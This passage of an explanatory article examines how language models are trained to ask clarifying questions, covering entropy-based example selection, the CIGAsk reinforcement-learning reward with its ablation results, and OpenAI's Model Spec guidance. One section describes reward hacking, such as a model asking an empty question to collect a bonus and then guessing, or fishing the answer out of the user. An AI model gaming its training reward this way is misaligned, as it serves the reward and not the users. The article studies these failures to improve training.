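The entropy in the second step measures how predictable the question's own words are, not how much the answers vary. If a question x has N tokens, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token i, then

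H(x) = (1/N) Σ Hᵢ

and the score is H(x) for the original question minus H(x) for the rewrite. This is a rather indirect measure of ambiguity. The name "Aldous Huxley" is easy to predict after "Brave New World", so adding it could lower the average even though it doesn't settle which edition the user means.

The method still worked better than using the dataset's labels. The table shows how well Llama 2 7B recognized ambiguous questions in a new trivia set after training on the same number of examples chosen in different ways. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

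| Questions used as ambiguous examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random questions labeled ambiguous | 72.1% |
| Labeled ambiguous, smallest drop in entropy | 70.3% |
| Labeled ambiguous, largest drop in entropy | 74.0% |
| Drop in entropy above the threshold, whatever the label | 75.7% |

The differences are modest, and the results varied by about 0.6 to 1.5 points between training runs. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a model that always asks for clarification scores 67% on a test where half the questions are ambiguous. But the trained model didn't ask about everything, and of the training methods compared, this one led to the fewest requests for clarification on clear questions that the model had previously answered correctly.

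The version trained on stock phrases usually scored slightly higher than the one trained to name the source of the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues attribute this to naming the source being harder. However, the test measured whether the model asked a question, not whether the question was useful. A user would probably prefer "Which edition?" to a general statement that the question is ambiguous.

### Rewarding questions that get useful replies

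A newer method, CIGAsk, also trains a model to ask useful questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained the model mainly on questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can answer or ask up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user and is told which year is meant.

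CIGAsk uses reinforcement learning, and the model's reward has three parts. One is the accuracy of the final answer. Another depends on how much the user's reply to each question helps:

0.3 × [log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)]

The probabilities come from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose that learning the year raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%. The reward for the question is then 0.3 × log 4, or about 0.42. In a published example, an untrained model asked for "more context", the user just repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. A question like that, or one that the user can't answer, would earn almost no reward.

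The third part, the ambiguity bonus, depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous.

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

A model's bonus rises by 0.6 if it asks instead of answering when a request is ambiguous, and falls by 0.3 if it asks when the request is clear. Based on this bonus alone, the model should ask whenever it thinks the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. The bonus doesn't account for the stakes, since this threshold is the same whether a mistake would waste a minute or a day.

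The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on 1,952 questions about financial tables. The answer score measures how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
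| Prompt to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

CIGAsk gave the best answers and asked about most of the ambiguous requests. But only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same mix, about three in five of the requests the model asked about were clear. Google's Gemma 2 9B was more selective after the same training, asking about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. Its answer score was 0.774, compared with a reported 0.726 for an earlier method on the same model, though the two evaluations differed.

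The last row of the table also bears on Herlihy and colleagues' explanation. That version of the model was rewarded for its final answer, after any questions, so the reward included the later benefit of asking. It still asked about only 8.7% of the ambiguous requests. It practically never asked before this training, so there may have been too few questions to reward. Judging whole conversations may therefore not be enough to teach a model to ask, even if judging single replies is part of what makes it guess.

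These results come from one training run per version, and chance differences between runs could be large. When Li and colleagues lowered the ambiguity bonus from 0.3 to 0.1, the answer score fell to 0.702, below the 0.736 without any bonus. It is hard to see why a small bonus would lead to a lower score than no bonus.

### How a model could exploit these rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn a reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. A model could collect the ambiguity bonus by asking any question and then guessing. Something like this seems to have happened with the smaller Qwen2.5 3B. When trained without the reward for useful replies, it asked questions roughly as often, but almost all its answers after asking were wrong.

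The model could also learn a shortcut for recognizing the requests labeled ambiguous. In financial tables, a request that doesn't mention a year is often ambiguous, so a model could do well by asking "Which year?" whenever one is missing. Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on general questions from two collections to see whether it carried over to other subjects. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one and 9.4% in the other, and they take these low rates to mean that it doesn't ask too much. But the second collection comes from the same Google searches as AmbigQA, where Min and colleagues found several valid answers to about half the questions, so the model may have missed most of the ambiguities in that collection.

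The reward for useful replies has a different weakness. The model can most easily make the right answer more probable by getting the user to reveal it, for instance by asking what figure they expect. Li and colleagues told the simulated user never to mention numbers and to push back on vague questions. Without such rules, the model could learn to rely on this tactic, which is useless with real users because they don't know the answer.

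CIGAsk calculates the reward with an unchanging copy of the model, because a model that calculated its own reward could increase that reward by changing how it estimates the probabilities instead of asking better questions. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead of the copy, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous requests.

In some simpler failures, the model wrote both a question and the user's reply to it, or restated the request without asking anything. CIGAsk penalizes badly formed questions, and these failures were about twice as common without the ambiguity bonus.

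The reward also depends on the user replying correctly. When Qwen2.5 3B played the user in place of GPT-4o, the answer score fell to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, this simulated user described its intention correctly only once. For example, when asked which expense it meant, it named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A good question can earn a low reward if the simulated user answers it wrongly, and real users' mistakes could have the same effect.

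### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behavior. By February 2025, the rule also covered stating assumptions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says that when a user's intention is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model should generally assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. If a message could either continue the earlier topic or start a new one, the model should lean toward treating it as a continuation.

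OpenAI doesn't define a robust answer, but one of its examples may illustrate the idea. If somebody asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI prefers a reply about the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning over a plain "no". The user could be a parent reading the reply aloud to a child. This vague hedge works because it suits both a child and an adult, but vagueness wouldn't help anyone who asks about Clay Matthews's sacks.

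The rules are stricter when a model can take actions. If the user's goals are unclear, the model should try to minimize costs that it can't undo. Before anything costly, it should lean toward asking for confirmation in three situations:

- An instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out "not".
- It is unclear where an instruction came from, for example because the user pasted in text without reading it closely.

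For example, a user might ask a model to unsubscribe them from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model should offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. It can then start without knowing exactly which emails the user would miss. A mistake the user can reverse wastes less time, so the model needs less confidence to act on a guess.

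For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree in advance on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In an example about booking a business trip to London, the model lists its assumptions in one message, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether they are right. This avoids a separate question about each booking.

OpenAI also warns against asking for approval too often, because users may start to confirm everything automatically. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the model's responses.

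OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again on October 29, 2026, so some of these rules may have changed. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version includes faithfulness to human intent among its five main values, gives clearer guidance on how a model should understand that intent, revises the rules on side effects, and changes some defaults.

### Whether the models follow the rules

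In March 2026, OpenAI described the *Model Spec* as partly a target, not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The tests of GPT-5.4 suggest that the model fell short of that target. In more than half of the cases where a question for a long research report lacked important information, it did not acknowledge the gap. It may have been right not to ask about some of these gaps, but it could still have stated an assumption.

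Showing that a particular response breaks the rules is harder, because "as appropriate", "trivial" and "costly" all leave room for judgment. If a model silently assumes that Clay Matthews means the son, one reader could consider that a safe guess while another thinks the model should have stated its assumption. A fair test would have several people decide in advance what the rules require for each prompt, and drop any prompts they disagree on.

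OpenAI's product descriptions may also affect what users expect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* promoted GPT-5.4 as getting work done "with less back and forth". In ChatGPT, the model could present a plan before it finished, so the user could correct the model while it worked. Like a stated assumption, a plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding without having to answer a question first, but only if they read it in time.

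### Whether models should ask or guess by default

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what a model should do by default. The argument for asking the user to clarify is that only the user knows what they meant. A model that assumes an average user will keep misunderstanding people who mean something less common.

The case for guessing is that many users don't have a particular reading in mind, or would accept any sensible one. Somebody who wants a dinner recipe may be happy with pasta or curry, and asking which they want gives them another decision to make. People also leave gaps because they expect the listener to fill them, as Herlihy and colleagues note, and a model that asks about every gap makes the user do that work.

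Suppose 100 people send the same ambiguous prompt, and 90 mean the common reading while 10 mean another. Answering a clarifying question takes each person one minute, and a wrong guess wastes five minutes.

| Default | Total time lost | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | 100 minutes | All 100 people, one minute each |
| Guess the common reading | 50 minutes | Ten people, five minutes each |

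Guessing wastes half as much time in total, but all of that time is lost by the ten people with the less common reading. If they are the same people each time, perhaps because they speak a different variety of English, the model will consistently work less well for them. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about training. Their ambiguity labels reflect the annotators' judgment, so a model trained on them may treat people worse if they phrase things differently.

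Asking everyone would waste less time in total than guessing if each wrong guess wasted more than ten minutes. For a short answer, stating the assumption is often a better default than asking or guessing silently, because the ten people would at least know that the model had guessed wrong.

Developers can also let the choice vary by user. A user's request overrides OpenAI's assumptions about the average user, so somebody who prefers questions can ask for them. One of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with CIGAsk trains a model to adjust to different penalties for asking questions. A developer could then set a low penalty for a lawyer drafting a contract and a high one for somebody who wants a quick recipe.
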